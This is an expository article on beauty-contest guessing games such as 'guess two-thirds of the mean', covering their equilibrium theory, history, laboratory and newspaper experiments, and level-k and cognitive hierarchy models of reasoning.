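# Beauty-contest games such as guess two-thirds of the mean: what they test and why they are poor models of real strategic choice

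## The rules of the game, its solution and where it came from

In a beauty-contest game, or guessing game, each player names a number, and whoever comes closest to a fixed multiple of the average, usually two-thirds, wins a prize. Economists use the game to study how people reason about the reasoning of others, since each player has to predict what the others will name while they do the same. Nagel's *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (1995) and a 1998 study by Teck-Hua Ho, Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt made it a standard laboratory task, and researchers now also give it to language models. The name comes from a passage in Keynes's *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936) that compares professional investment to a newspaper competition for picking pretty faces. That competition rewards matching the average choice, so it lacks the multiple that makes the experiments informative.

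### The rules

In Nagel's version, the players each choose a number between 0 and 100 at the same time, without talking to each other. The target is the average of these numbers multiplied by a constant, p, which everyone knows in advance. The player whose number is closest to the target wins a fixed prize, players who tie split it, and the rest get nothing.

Suppose p = 2/3 and four people name 10, 30, 50 and 70. The average is 40, the target is 26.7, and the player who named 30 wins. The prize is the same whether the winning number is 3 or 60, so nobody has a reason to prefer high or low numbers for their own sake. The other players get nothing, however close their guesses were.

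A *best response* is the choice that does best given what a player believes the others will do. Suppose one player out of fifteen is sure that the other fourteen will all say 50. Two-thirds of 50 is 33.3, but the player's own number counts in the average and lowers it slightly, so the number that hits the target exactly is about 32.6. Nagel notes that this correction is small in groups of fifteen to eighteen and saw no sign that anybody computed it. The player does not need to hit the target exactly, because any number between roughly 13.4 and 50 is closer to it than 50 is and wins the whole prize. So the best response to this belief is a wide band of numbers. Most presentations of the game skip this fact, but it matters for the solution.

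### Removing numbers step by step

The usual solution starts from the top of the range. Even if everybody says 100, the target is only 66.7. Whatever the other players do, saying 66.7 therefore does at least as well as saying 80, and sometimes it wins where 80 would have lost. That makes 80 a *dominated choice*, one that never does better than some other choice and sometimes does worse. The same is true of every number above 66.7.

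If a player thinks that the others have worked this out too, she will expect nobody to choose a number above 66.7. The target then cannot exceed two-thirds of 66.7, so every number above 44.4 is also dominated. *Iterated dominance* means repeatedly removing dominated choices, including those that become dominated only after earlier removals. Each round lowers the highest remaining number by a third and, as Nagel spells out, requires one more layer of belief about the other players.

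| Round | Highest number left | What a player must believe to get this far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7 | Nothing about the others |
| 2 | 44.4 | The others avoid dominated numbers |
| 3 | 29.6 | The others also believe that everyone avoids them |
| 4 | 19.8 | The others also believe that everyone believes this |

After n rounds the ceiling is 100 × (2/3)ⁿ. Ten rounds bring it to 1.7 and twelve bring it below 1, but no finite number of rounds brings it to 0. Reaching 0 requires *common knowledge* of rationality: everyone is rational, everyone knows that everyone is, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. An organiser can make the value of p common knowledge by reading it aloud, but has no comparable way to make rationality common knowledge. A player who believes the first two rows of the table but doubts the third has no reason, on this argument, to rule out a number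 like 35.

Seel and Tsakas (2017), in *Rationalizability and Nash equilibria in guessing games*, show that the argument depends on a stronger assumption than rationality in game theorists' usual sense. In that sense, a choice is rational if it is a best response to some belief about what the others will do, however odd. A player who is certain that everybody else will say 95 expects to win with 90. No choice can do better than win, so 90 is a best response to that belief. By this standard, the first round of elimination removes only 100 and the second removes nothing. Every number below 100 is *rationalizable*, meaning that a rational player could choose it while believing that the others are rational, believe each other to be rational, and so on.

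To get from 100 to 66.7 in one step, then, players must also be cautious. They must avoid any number that could do worse than another but never better, even when they are sure it won't do worse. Such a number is called *weakly* dominated, while a strictly dominated one does worse in every case. Caution seems reasonable to expect of someone playing for money against strangers, but it is an extra assumption, and people often leave it out when they claim that common knowledge of rationality forces everyone to 0.

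### Why 0 is the only equilibrium

Finding the game's *Nash equilibrium* gives the same answer without the layers of belief. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which nobody gains by changing only their own. Nagel proves in a footnote that when p is below 1, the only equilibrium is for everybody to say 0.

Suppose there were another equilibrium, in which at least one player sometimes names a positive number. Let k be the highest number anyone ever names in it. The average cannot be higher than k, so the target, which is a fraction of the average, must be below k. But then a player who names k can improve the chance of winning by naming a smaller number, which contradicts the assumption of equilibrium. This holds for any k above 0, so no other equilibrium exists.

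If fifteen people all say 30, the target is 20 and they split the prize fifteen ways. Any one of them could win all of it by switching to 29, which would then be the closest guess. This incentive to go lower disappears only when everyone says 0, the lowest number allowed. Moving up from 0 doesn't help. If fourteen players say 0 and the last one says 15, the average is 1 and the target is 0.67, which is much closer to 0 than to 15.

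The proof is short partly because Nash equilibrium assumes so much. Seel and Tsakas note that it requires the players' beliefs about each other to be correct, on top of everything that rationalizability requires. It identifies a state that no player would want to leave unilaterally, but doesn't explain how strangers would get there on a first attempt. Choosing 0 is also a bad idea for someone who doubts that the others will choose it. Nobody in Nagel's first rounds with p = 2/3 chose 0, and anyone who had would have lost.

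### Changing p

Both arguments depend on the target lying below the average, so they fail once p reaches 1.

At p = 1 the target is the average. If everybody says 50, the target is 50 and nobody gains by changing their number. The same holds for any other number the group could settle on, so with more than two players there are infinitely many equilibria, and no number is dominated. The players now have to coordinate by guessing which number the others will find obvious, and extra rounds of reasoning don't help them.

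When p is above 1, players have an incentive to guess above the average instead of below it. With p = 4/3, a value Nagel also used, a group that all says 30 faces a target of 40, and a player who switches to 31 wins. Guesses can rise this way until they reach 100, the highest number allowed, so everybody saying 100 is an equilibrium even though the target is then 133. Everybody saying 0 is also an equilibrium if the group has more than 2p members, because a single player who guesses higher doesn't raise the average enough to win. Nagel shows that these are the only two equilibria and that no number is dominated when p is above 1, so elimination cannot begin.

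Seel and Tsakas find something similar when players may name only whole numbers. Every number from 0 to 100 is rationalizable when p lies between a value just under 1 and half the number of players. They call this region the "experimenter's nightmare", since no guess in it is a mistake under the theory, and they note that Nagel's sessions with p = 4/3 and fifteen to eighteen players fall inside it. The theory gives a precise prediction again only when p exceeds half the number of players, which for a group of three means p above 1.5. The only rationalizable choice is then 100.

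### Whole numbers

Many versions of the game allow only whole numbers, which adds an equilibrium. If p = 2/3 and everybody says 1, the target is 0.67, which is nearer to 1 than to 0. A player who switches to 0 lowers the target slightly, but with more than four players not by enough to win, so nobody has a reason to switch. Everybody saying 2 is not an equilibrium, because the target is 1.33 and a player who switches to 1 wins.

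López (2001), in *On p-Beauty Contest Integer Games*, works out the general rule. On a range starting at 0, with N players and p below 1, everybody naming the same whole number x is an equilibrium if x is 0 or if x is no larger than

(1 − 2p/N) / (2(1 − p)).

For p = 2/3 this bound is always below 1.5, so 0 and 1 are the only candidates however large the group. For p at or below 1/2, only 0 qualifies. As p approaches 1, the denominator shrinks and the number of candidates grows. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt used p = 0.9 with seven players in one set-up, which gives candidates from 0 to 3. With p = 0.99 and a thousand players, the candidates would run from 0 to 49.

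López argues that this also affects experiments that allow decimals, because the experimenter has to round the average somewhere. A game rounded to one decimal place is a whole-number game on a finer grid. By this reasoning, Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3 had two equilibria, at 0 and at 0.1. Conclusions about human behaviour are unlikely to depend on the difference between 0 and 0.1, but the point matters more when p is close to 1.

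The two ways of reasoning towards the solution also give different results here. With more than four players and p = 2/3, iterated dominance rules out neither 0 nor 1, since each is a best reply when everyone else picks it. López shows that a group that starts high and repeatedly best responds to its own previous round ends up at 1 and stays there. Seel and Tsakas add that if players drop only strictly dominated numbers, they can remove just one per round: first 100, then 99, then 98. Getting down to 1 takes 99 rounds, so the number of reasoning steps the solution requires depends heavily on which kind of dominance is used.

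### Two players

When there are only two players and p is below 1, the lower number always wins. The average of two numbers is their midpoint, and the target is a fraction of that average, so it lies below the midpoint and is closer to the lower number.

If the numbers are 20 and 60, for instance, the average is 40 and the target is 26.7, which is 6.7 away from 20 and 33.3 away from 60. Since nobody can go below 0, a player who says 0 wins against any positive number and ties against another 0. This makes 0 *weakly dominant*, meaning that it never does worse than any other choice and does better against some of the opponent's choices.

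Grosskopf and Nagel (2007), in *Rational Reasoning or Adaptive Behavior*, stress that a player in the two-person game needs no view about whether the opponent is rational, let alone common knowledge of rationality, because 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. About nine in ten of their first-time players still chose a higher number. Adding a third player makes the best choice depend on the others again. If the numbers are 0, 30 and 60, the average is 30 and the target is 20, so 30 wins and 0 loses.

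When p = 1, every round of the two-player game is a tie, since both players are always equally far from the midpoint of their numbers. When p is above 1, the higher number wins and 100 replaces 0 as the solution.

### From Keynes to the laboratory

Keynes compared professional investment in the stock market to newspaper competitions in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose choice is closest to the average preferences of all the entrants. A sensible entrant ignores personal taste and asks which faces the others will pick, knowing that the others are asking the same thing. This leads to what Keynes calls the third degree, "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", and he adds that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

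This contest involves the same layered reasoning, but entrants try to match the average itself, so in the terms of the guessing game p = 1. Nagel points out that an experimenter could not then tell the different steps of reasoning apart. In a numerical version, if an unreflective player says 50, someone who expects this also says 50, and so does someone who expects that second answer. With p = 2/3, the same three people would say 50, about 33 and about 22, because the multiplier makes each further step produce a different number.

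The version with a multiplier seems to have begun as a tiebreaker. In 1981 Alain Ledoux, the editor of the French puzzle magazine *Jeux et Stratégie*, had some 4,000 readers tied at the top of a competition. To separate them, he sent out more puzzles. The last question asked for a whole number between 1 and one billion, and whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average would win. Seel and Tsakas put the number of players at 2,898. The average was about 135 million, so the target was about 90 million, or 9 percent of the maximum. That is low for a first attempt, but the players had already solved a string of hard puzzles and knew that their rivals had too.

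Economists forgot Ledoux for about three decades. In *A Historical Note on the Beauty Contest*, Bühren, Frank and Nagel (2012) describe how the "forgotten inventor" turned up among more than 6,000 chess players in an online experiment with the same game. Until then, Hervé Moulin usually got the credit, and his 1986 textbook on game theory for the social sciences had brought the game to economists. López (2001) names him as the person who introduced it, and *Inspired and inspiring* (Nagel, Bühren and Frank 2016) also describes him as central to the game's initial inspiration. Nagel says the textbook example was meant to illustrate rationalizability, while López says it was meant to illustrate the removal of weakly dominated choices, and the result of Seel and Tsakas implies that these are different things.

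Nagel came across the game as a student, when the French economist Roger Guesnerie played it with his class as a demonstration. Nagel first wrote up her own experiments in a University of Bonn discussion paper, *Experimental Results on Interactive Competitive Guessing*, which the 1995 article dates to 1993. Both papers use the word "guessing". López traces the label "beauty contest" to a 1997 paper by John Duffy and Nagel and to the 1998 study by Ho, Camerer and Weigelt, which borrowed it from Keynes.

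## What people chose in the first experiments

Nagel ran ten sessions with 15 to 18 people in each, 166 in all. They sat far apart in a large classroom so that they could not talk. Three sessions used p = 1/2, four used p = 2/3 and three used p = 4/3, and nobody took part in more than one session. The players heard the instructions read aloud, wrote a number on a card, and could explain their choice on a separate sheet. After each round they saw every number, the average and the target on the blackboard, without names. The winner got 20 DM, about $13 at the time, and everybody got 5 DM for turning up. Each group knew from the start that it would play four rounds, which took about 45 minutes.

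### First guesses

In the first round the players had only the rules to go on.

| p | Players | Mean | Median | p × mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 48 | 27.05 | 17 | 13.5 |
| 2/3 | 67 | 36.73 | 33 | 24.5 |
| 4/3 | 51 | 60.12 | 66 | 80.2 |

Hardly anyone's first choice was near an equilibrium. When p was below 1, nobody chose 0 and only 6 percent chose a number below 10. When p was 4/3, where both 0 and 100 are equilibria, 10 percent chose 1, 99 or 100.

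Guesses rose with p, and the differences between the three sets of sessions were far too large to be due to chance. Dominated choices were also fairly rare. With p = 2/3, only 10 percent of players chose a number above 67, although about a third of random guesses would fall there. Nagel points out that players may have ruled out these numbers because they saw that they cannot do better than 67, or they may have started from a point that never led them there. Someone who thinks "the average will be about 50, so I'll say 33" avoids every dominated number without thinking about dominance.

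### Counting steps down from 50

Her model of the first round follows the second explanation. A player of degree 0 chooses 50, either because it is the average of a random pick between 0 and 100 or because it stands out as the middle. A player of degree 1 expects the others to average 50 and chooses 50 × p. A player of degree 2 expects the others to choose 50 × p and chooses 50 × p². In general, a player of degree n chooses 50 × pⁿ. For p = 2/3, players of degrees 0 to 3 choose 50, 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

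Iterated dominance produces a sequence that starts at 100 instead of 50. With p = 1/2, the sequences from both starting points include 50, 25 and 12.5, so guesses near those numbers can't distinguish them, which is why Nagel also used p = 2/3. Guesses in the 2/3 sessions did not cluster around the sequence from 100. With p = 4/3, a process that starts at 100 stays there, so it cannot explain the peaks in the guesses.

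She drew an interval around each step from 50 to test whether guesses clustered there. The interval for step n runs from 50 × pⁿ⁺¹ᐟ⁴ to 50 × pⁿ⁻¹ᐟ⁴, rounded to whole numbers, except that the interval for step 0 is cut off at 50. For p = 2/3 this gives 45–50, 30–37, 20–25 and 13–16, leaving gaps at 38–44, 26–29 and 17–19. If people did not reason in these steps, the intervals should hold no more guesses than expected from their widths.

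Guesses were significantly more concentrated near the reasoning steps than between them, at the 1 percent level for two values of p and at the 5 percent level for the third. With p at 1/2 or 2/3, almost half of all guesses fell near step 1 or step 2, with few in the gap between them. Only 6 to 10 percent of guesses were at step 3 or beyond.

Taking about two steps was also the best strategy. With p = 2/3, the best choice was about 25, which is inside the interval for step 2, and about a quarter of the players chose numbers in that interval. A player who reasoned four steps and chose 10 would have been further from winning than one who stopped at two.

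The clustering test has a weakness, because people who simply like round numbers would produce much the same clustering. The intervals for p = 2/3 cover 24 of the 38 whole numbers from 13 to 50, which the test allows for, but they also contain every multiple of five in that range except 40. Sixty-seven players are too few to settle whether the guesses are at 33 and 22 or only near them.

### Three newspaper contests

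Newspaper and magazine contests produced much larger samples. In 1997, readers of the *Financial Times*, the Spanish business daily *Expansión* and the German science magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft* played the game with p = 2/3. *One, two, (three), infinity* (Bosch-Domènech, Montalvo and colleagues, 2002) compared these contests with fourteen smaller experiments, covering more than 8,000 choices in total. An earlier working paper on the comparison (Nagel, Bosch-Domènech and colleagues, 1999) describes the contests in detail.

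| | *Financial Times* | *Expansión* | *Spektrum* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 1,476 | 3,696 | 2,728 |
| Allowed numbers | Whole, 0 to 100 | 1 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Time to answer | 13 days | 1 week | 2 weeks |
| Prize | Two business-class return flights from London to New York or Chicago | 100,000 pesetas (about $800) | 1,000 DM (about $600) |
| Mean | 18.91 | 25.47 | 22.08 |
| Winning number | 13 | 16.99 | 14.7 |

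In all three contests the most popular numbers were 33, 22 and the equilibrium, which was 0 in *Spektrum*, 1 in *Expansión*, and 0 or 1 in the *Financial Times*. A preference for round numbers doesn't explain the peaks at 33 and 22, so they are better evidence that people reasoned in steps from 50 than the intervals in the classroom data are. There was a weaker peak around 15, the third step, and no notable peak between that and the equilibrium. Nagel and colleagues also read the explanations that readers sent in and found nobody who had stopped after exactly four steps. Readers who got past the second or third step tended to see where the sequence was going and skip to its end, which is why the paper has "infinity" in its title.

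The organisers gave up a good deal of control to get these numbers. The *Financial Times* allowed only whole numbers because its lawyer thought decimals would make the contest a game of luck, and British law did not let private bodies run gambles. The newspaper also illustrated the rules with five people who choose 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, so that 20 wins. That example may have nudged readers towards low numbers, and guesses above 50 were much rarer there than in the other two contests. Once Nagel and colleagues dropped all guesses above 50, they could not statistically distinguish the *Financial Times* and *Spektrum* distributions, although the first paper's readers were largely British business people and the second's were German science readers.

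Some *Expansión* readers tried to rig the result. One asked friends to enter 100 and pass the request on, without telling them that this would raise the target towards that reader's own number. The scheme had little chance of working against 3,696 entries, since a hundred recruits would have raised the average by about two points and the target by 1.3.

### Who chose 0

The share of players who chose the equilibrium varied far more between groups than the position of the peaks did. None of the undergraduates in the four Bonn laboratory sessions chose it. About 7 percent of economics students at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona, who took the question home for a week, chose it, and so did an average of 13 percent of the newspaper readers. Among 146 economists and students of game theory, the share was between 20 and 40 percent, depending on the session. *A Finite Mixture Analysis of Beauty-Contest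 Data Using Generalized Beta Distributions* (2010), a reanalysis of the same data, attributes equilibrium reasoning to 62 percent of this last group and 4 percent of the laboratory students.

The theorists' low guesses may reflect their training in game theory, but also the fact that they were playing against other theorists. In two of their sessions the median guess was close to 0, so guessing 0 came much closer to winning than it would have in a Bonn classroom.

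Nagel and colleagues suggest that time to think also matters, because the take-home students reached the equilibrium more often than the laboratory students in Bonn. But the two groups also attended different universities, and the take-home students, who were in Barcelona, were free to talk to each other. The closer comparison is between the take-home students and others from the same Barcelona economics course who answered in class in about five minutes. In the working paper's estimates, 14 percent of the classroom group were at or near the equilibrium, compared with 7 percent of the take-home group, who had a week. With 138 and 119 students in the two groups, that gap may be noise, but it doesn't support the idea that a week of thinking leads people to 0.

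Many people who found the equilibrium chose a higher number anyway. Nagel and colleagues drew a random sample of 50 from the *Spektrum* comments that described the full argument down to 0. Twenty-one of these readers had submitted a number between 0 and 1. The other 29 had submitted higher numbers, though 19 of them stayed below 10. The 50 numbers averaged 6. The winning number was 14.7, so even most of the readers who allowed for less thorough opponents guessed too low.

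The entrants who came closest to winning tended to have collected data. Twenty-one *Spektrum* readers said they had first tried the game on friends, relatives or school classes. Half of them submitted a number between 12 and 17, the range that contained the winning number in all three contests, compared with 14 percent of all *Spektrum* entrants. One reader recruited 150 people through an internet newsgroup, found that 14.81 won there, and sent in 14.2. An eighth-grade mathematics class in Göttingen reasoned down from 66⅔ over two lessons and entered 0.0228623, which was closer to the theoretical solution but much further from the winning number.

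If guesses reflected strategic ability in general, strong chess players should stand out. *6000 chess players took part in our beauty contest* (Bühren and Frank, 2009) reports the results of an online contest for chess players with p = 2/3. The mean guess was 32.2 and the target 21.5, not far below the Bonn students' target of 24.5. The 28 grandmasters averaged 33.0, slightly higher than everybody else. Across the whole sample, a player rated 200 points higher guessed about one number lower, a tiny effect for such a large gap in playing strength. The grandmasters may have seen the solution and deliberately guessed higher because they expected others to miss it, but then their guesses should have been closer to the target than other players' guesses, and Bühren and Frank found no sign of this.

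### What changed over four rounds

A single guess gives no information about learning, and for that the repeated sessions are more useful. In Nagel's sessions with p = 2/3, the median guess fell in every round:

| Session | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 29 | 14 | 10 |
| 5 | 35 | 17 | 9 | 3 |
| 6 | 28 | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| 7 | 33 | 20 | 12.5 | 8 |

The median guess fell more with p = 1/2, dropping by 88 to 98 percent between the first and last rounds, compared with 70 to 91 percent for p = 2/3. In the last round with p = 1/2, more than half of the guesses were below 1, but only three of the 48 players chose exactly 0.

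In the sessions with p = 4/3, choices rose and ended much closer to an equilibrium. By the second round 100 was already the best choice, and the share of players who chose it rose from 16 percent in that round to 59 and then 68 percent. Some of those who chose lower numbers explained that they wanted to pull the average down again. Others wrote that the prize would be split among too many players to make the obvious answer worth giving.

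It is tempting to read the falling numbers as people thinking more deeply with practice. To check this, Nagel replaced 50 by the average of the previous round and counted steps from there. If the last average was 36, step 1 is 24 and step 2 is 16. The intervals now have no gaps, so every guess belongs to a step or lies above the old average. The percentages for p = 2/3 are:

| Position of the guess | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
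|---|---|---|---|
| Above the previous average | 13.4 | 10.5 | 6.0 |
| Step 0 | 14.9 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| Step 1 | 20.9 | 16.4 | 10.4 |
| Step 2 | 31.3 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Step 3 | 11.9 | 17.9 | 25.3 |
| Higher steps | 7.5 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

Step 2 was the most common in every round, and she concludes that depth of reasoning did not increase. Guesses fell because the starting point fell. Players also had little reason to go deeper, because when the group's average drops by about a third each round, the new target is about two-thirds of two-thirds of the old average, which is step 2. In five or more of the seven sessions with p below 1, step 2 was the best choice in each of the first three rounds.

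The conclusion is fair for the most common step but less so for the whole distribution. Between rounds 2 and 4, the share of guesses at step 3 or beyond rose from 19 to 33 percent, while the share at steps 0 and 1 fell from 36 to 13 percent. In the last round with p = 1/2, 44 percent of guesses were at step 3 or beyond and only 29 percent at step 2. So some players moved to guesses further below the previous average, but it is unclear whether they reasoned their way to them. After the first round, guesses no longer clustered around the steps, and most written comments contained no calculation, only the remark that the average would fall.

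### Adjusting to the last result

The steps did not describe the later rounds well, so Nagel proposed a simpler account called *learning-direction theory*. It assumes that players check whether they aimed too high or too low in the last round and adjust accordingly, without needing to predict anyone's reasoning.

Players correct the ratio of their guess to the previous round's average, or to 50 in the first round. Nagel calls this ratio the adjustment factor. The best factor, known only after the round, is the target divided by the same average or by 50.

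In session 7, for instance, the first average was 36.4 and the target 24.3, so the best factor was 24.3/50, or 0.49. A player who guessed 33 had a factor of 0.66, which was too high. The theory predicts that this player will use a lower factor next time and so guess below 0.66 × 36.4, or 24. A player who guessed 10 had a factor of 0.2, which was too low, so the theory predicts a second guess above 0.2 × 36.4, or 7.3. A second guess of 8 would fit the theory even though it is lower than 10, because 8 is a larger fraction of 36.4 than 10 is of 50. Most guesses can therefore keep falling while some players raise their factors and others lower them.

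She left out the moves that players made after winning, since they had nothing to correct. Of the remaining moves, 73 percent went in the predicted direction, ranging from 67 to 78 percent across sessions. For comparison, she counted how often players lowered their factor regardless of what had happened to them, as they would if their reasoning steadily deepened. They did so in only 58 percent of moves, and the learning theory did better in every session.

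Some of that 73 percent would appear even without learning. If players drew a new factor at random each round, those who had just drawn a very high one would usually draw a lower one next, and those who had drawn a very low one would usually draw a higher one. Both moves would count as successes for the theory. The 73 percent should therefore be compared with a baseline above 50 percent, and Nagel's comparison with a general downward drift doesn't remove this effect. The theory also doesn't predict the size of a correction, but it does explain how groups can approach an equilibrium that few of their members have worked out.

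### Games with a last step

Four rounds are not many, and with p = 2/3 elimination never reaches 0 in a finite number of steps. In *Iterated dominance and iterated best response in experimental "p-beauty contests"*, Ho, Camerer and Weigelt (1998) compared such games with ones in which elimination does end. They put 277 students into 55 groups, 27 with three members and 28 with seven. Each group played one game for ten rounds and then another for ten more.

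They introduce the game with a story about a long, thin country with natural attractions at its northern tip. Developers each choose where on the coast to build a resort. The government then builds an airport at the average location of all the resorts and attractions, and the resort closest to the airport gets a fixed number of extra visitors. The attractions pull the average north, which has the same effect as the multiplier in the game. With ten resorts and five attractions, the airport is two-thirds as far from the tip as the average resort. In equilibrium, every developer builds at the tip.

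In the laboratory, the games in which eliminating dominated numbers has no last step used numbers from 0 to 100 and p = 0.7 or 0.9. Those with a last step used numbers from 100 to 200 and p = 1.1 or 1.3. The average there can't be below 100, so with p = 1.3 the target is at least 130 and all lower numbers are dominated. If nobody goes below 130, the target is at least 169. If nobody goes below 169, the target is above 200, and only 200 is left. The elimination takes three steps with p = 1.3 and eight with p = 1.1.

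Whether a game had a last step made little difference at first, since only 2.2 percent of all first-round guesses were at the equilibrium. But over all ten rounds, players chose the equilibrium 51.6 percent of the time in games with a last step and 4.9 percent in the others.

The gap between 51.6 and 4.9 percent may have more to do with how easily players can learn the equilibrium than with how many steps of reasoning lead to it. Nagel's sessions with p = 4/3 cast doubt on the idea that people reach the equilibrium when the dominance reasoning is short enough, because no number is dominated in that game, yet 68 percent chose 100 by the fourth round. Her game and the 100-to-200 games both have a ceiling that the target can pass. With p = 1.3, the target exceeds 200 when the average is above 154, so 200 is the best choice as long as the average stays there. Players who only react to the previous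 round will find it. With p below 1, the target never passes the floor. It stays above 0 as long as anybody names a positive number, and a player who jumps to 0 early usually loses to someone who has stayed a little higher.

Groups of seven converged faster than groups of three, although careful best responding would have brought the smaller groups down faster. A player's own number has more weight in the average of a small group, so the number that hits the target exactly is lower. With p = 0.7, it is 61 percent of the other players' average in a group of three and 67 percent in a group of seven. A likely reason for the slower convergence in small groups is that one odd guess disturbs them more and makes the last result less useful for predicting the next one.

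Some players made what Ho and colleagues call "spoiler" guesses, numbers far from where the rest of the group had settled. If two players in a group of three guess 1 and the third guesses 100, the target with p = 0.7 rises to 23.8. In a group of seven, one such guess raises it only to 10.6. In a three-player game with p = 1.3, a spoiler who guesses 100 while the other two guess 200 changes nothing, because the target is still above 200.

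The same thing seems to have happened in Bonn. In one of the p = 1/2 sessions, the median fell from 3.3 to 0.57 in the last round while the mean rose from 3.8 to 13. Nagel suspected that the all-or-nothing prize provoked some of this behaviour, since a player with little hope of winning loses nothing by naming a silly number. She and John Duffy also tried a version in which the target was a fraction of the median, which a few extreme guesses barely affect. Guesses were about the same as in the usual game in the first round and slightly lower by the fourth.

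Students who had already played ten rounds of one kind of game made first guesses in the other kind that were no closer to its equilibrium than beginners' guesses, but they then converged on it faster.

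## Turning a number into a level of reasoning

A player who writes 22 may have reasoned two steps down from 50. Or she may have ruled out the dominated numbers and taken two-thirds of the middle of what was left, or picked the day of her birthday. Nagel's counting rule assigns step 2 in all three cases. Economists have since built explicit models of how a player at each level thinks, and the level they assign to a guess depends on the model they use.

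### The level-k model

Nagel's steps are the simplest case of what economists now call the level-k model. Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson proposed a similar model at about the same time, for games with a small table of payoffs. The level-k model starts from a *level-0* player, who does not think about the others. A *level-1* player best responds to the belief that everyone else is at level 0, a level-2 player to the belief that everyone else is at level 1, and a *level-k* player to the belief that everyone else is at level k − 1.

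In the guessing game, level 0 usually means picking a number between 0 and 100 at random, with every number equally likely, so these picks average 50. If players at every higher level choose p times the average they expect, this gives Nagel's sequence, in which a level-k player chooses 50 × pᵏ. When p = 2/3, players at levels 1, 2 and 3 choose 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8.

Everyone above level 0 responds sensibly to a belief about the others, but the belief is usually wrong, since the others don't all think exactly one step less. In *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of these models, Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012) stress that level-k players differ from equilibrium players only in having false beliefs. They also point out that the model works even if nobody is at level 0. Level 0 can simply be what level-1 players believe about the others.

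The formula ignores the player's own effect on the average. To include it, let m be the mean of the other n − 1 guesses and x the player's own guess. The average of all n guesses is ((n − 1)m + x)/n, and x hits the target when it equals p times that. Solving for x gives

x = p(n − 1)/(n − p) × m.

Ho, Camerer and Weigelt needed this correction because some of their groups had only three members. With p = 0.7 and the others averaging 50, the level 1 guess is 35 by the simple formula, but the corrected formula gives 30.4 in a group of three and 33.3 in a group of seven. At level 2, the simple formula gives 24.5, and the corrected one gives 18.5 in a group of three and 22.2 in a group of seven. So a guess of 24 in a three-player group is almost exactly level 2 by the simple formula but about halfway between levels 1 and 2 by the corrected one.

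### The cognitive hierarchy model

It is odd to assume that a player who can reason three steps believes everybody else reasons exactly two. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) instead let each player best respond to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-3 player in their model believes the other players are a mix of levels 0, 1 and 2. She is right about how common these levels are relative to each other, but she assumes that nobody reasons as far as she does or further.

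To work out the mixture, the model needs the share of players at each level. Camerer and colleagues use a Poisson distribution, in which the share at level k is

f(k) = e^(−τ) τᵏ / k!

The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps of reasoning players take. The share of players who take k steps is τ/k times the share who take k − 1, so high levels quickly become rare. Camerer and colleagues justify this decline by the limits of working memory, since each further step requires all the earlier calculations and one more.

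With τ = 1.5, level 1 has one and a half times as many players as level 0. A level-2 player therefore expects 40 percent of the others to average 50 and 60 percent to choose 33.3. This gives an overall average of 40, so the level-2 player chooses two-thirds of that, 26.7. A level-3 player also allows for level-2 players who choose 26.7, expects an average of 35.9 and chooses 23.9.

| Level | Share of players if τ = 1.5 | Level-k guess | Cognitive hierarchy guess |
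|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 50 on average | 50 on average |
| 1 | 33% | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 2 | 25% | 22.2 | 26.7 |
| 3 | 13% | 14.8 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 5% | 9.9 | 22.8 |

A guess of 24 is closest to level 2 under level-k and to level 3 under the cognitive hierarchy with τ = 1.5. Guesses under the cognitive hierarchy stop falling at about 22.3, however many steps a player takes, because a player at a very high level has nearly correct beliefs about everybody and so guesses the actual target. A guess of 15 therefore indicates level 3 under level-k, but under the cognitive hierarchy it can come only from a level-0 player who chose it by chance.

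Camerer and colleagues count this convergence as an advantage. In a level-k model, beliefs about the other players get less accurate as the level rises, so the highest-level players guess furthest from the winning number. They concede that the level-k model fits the data about as well.

They estimated τ for 24 sets of guesses, choosing for each set the value that brought the predicted mean closest to the actual one. The estimates run from 0 to 4.9, with a mean of 1.61 and a median of 1.30. The estimate is 1.1 for Nagel's students in the 2/3 game, 3.0 for the newspaper readers and 3.7 for the game theorists.

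Each τ is fitted to a single mean, so it is largely the mean guess on another scale rather than a measurement of how far people think. A fairer test of the model is whether it also predicts the rest of the distribution. It predicts the spread well for Nagel's students, with a standard deviation of 19.4 against an actual 20.0, but poorly for the newspaper readers, with 10.6 against 20.2. It also predicts that the readers' most common guess would be 24, when it was 1. The model does not allow for readers who see the whole sequence and skip to its end, so it can match the newspaper group's low mean only by adding a step or two to everybody's reasoning.

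### Estimating levels by likelihood

Few people choose exactly 33.3 or 22.2, so a level-k model needs a rule for assigning other guesses to levels. Nagel drew an interval around each level's predicted guess. Ho, Camerer and Weigelt gave each level a probability curve and estimated the share of players at each level.

They describe level-0 guesses by a bell curve, with a mean and a spread that they estimate from the data instead of fixing the mean at 50. A level-1 player imagines the others' guesses as draws from that curve and best responds to them, so the level-1 curve sits lower and is narrower. The level-2 curve follows from the level-1 curve in the same way, and so on. The probability of observing a particular guess x is then

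w₀f₀(x) + w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + w₃f₃(x),

where f₀ to f₃ are the curves and w₀ to w₃ are the shares of players at each level. Multiplying these probabilities over all the players gives the *likelihood* of the whole data set. The estimates are the shares and the curve that make it as large as possible.

Ho and colleagues also applied this method to Nagel's p = 2/3 data. It puts 28 percent of her players at level 0, while her own method puts 13 percent there. Both methods use the same guesses, so the difference must come from the methods.

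In Nagel's count, level 0 is a narrow band that ends at 50, and guesses above 50 belong to no level, whereas the likelihood method must assign every guess to a level. A guess of 80 is far out in the tail of the level-1 curve and even further out for the higher levels, so almost all the weight goes to level 0. About seven of the 67 players chose numbers above 67, which explains a good part of the gap. Because the level-0 curve is wide, it also covers guesses in the 40s and 50s that are too far from 33 to look like level 1.

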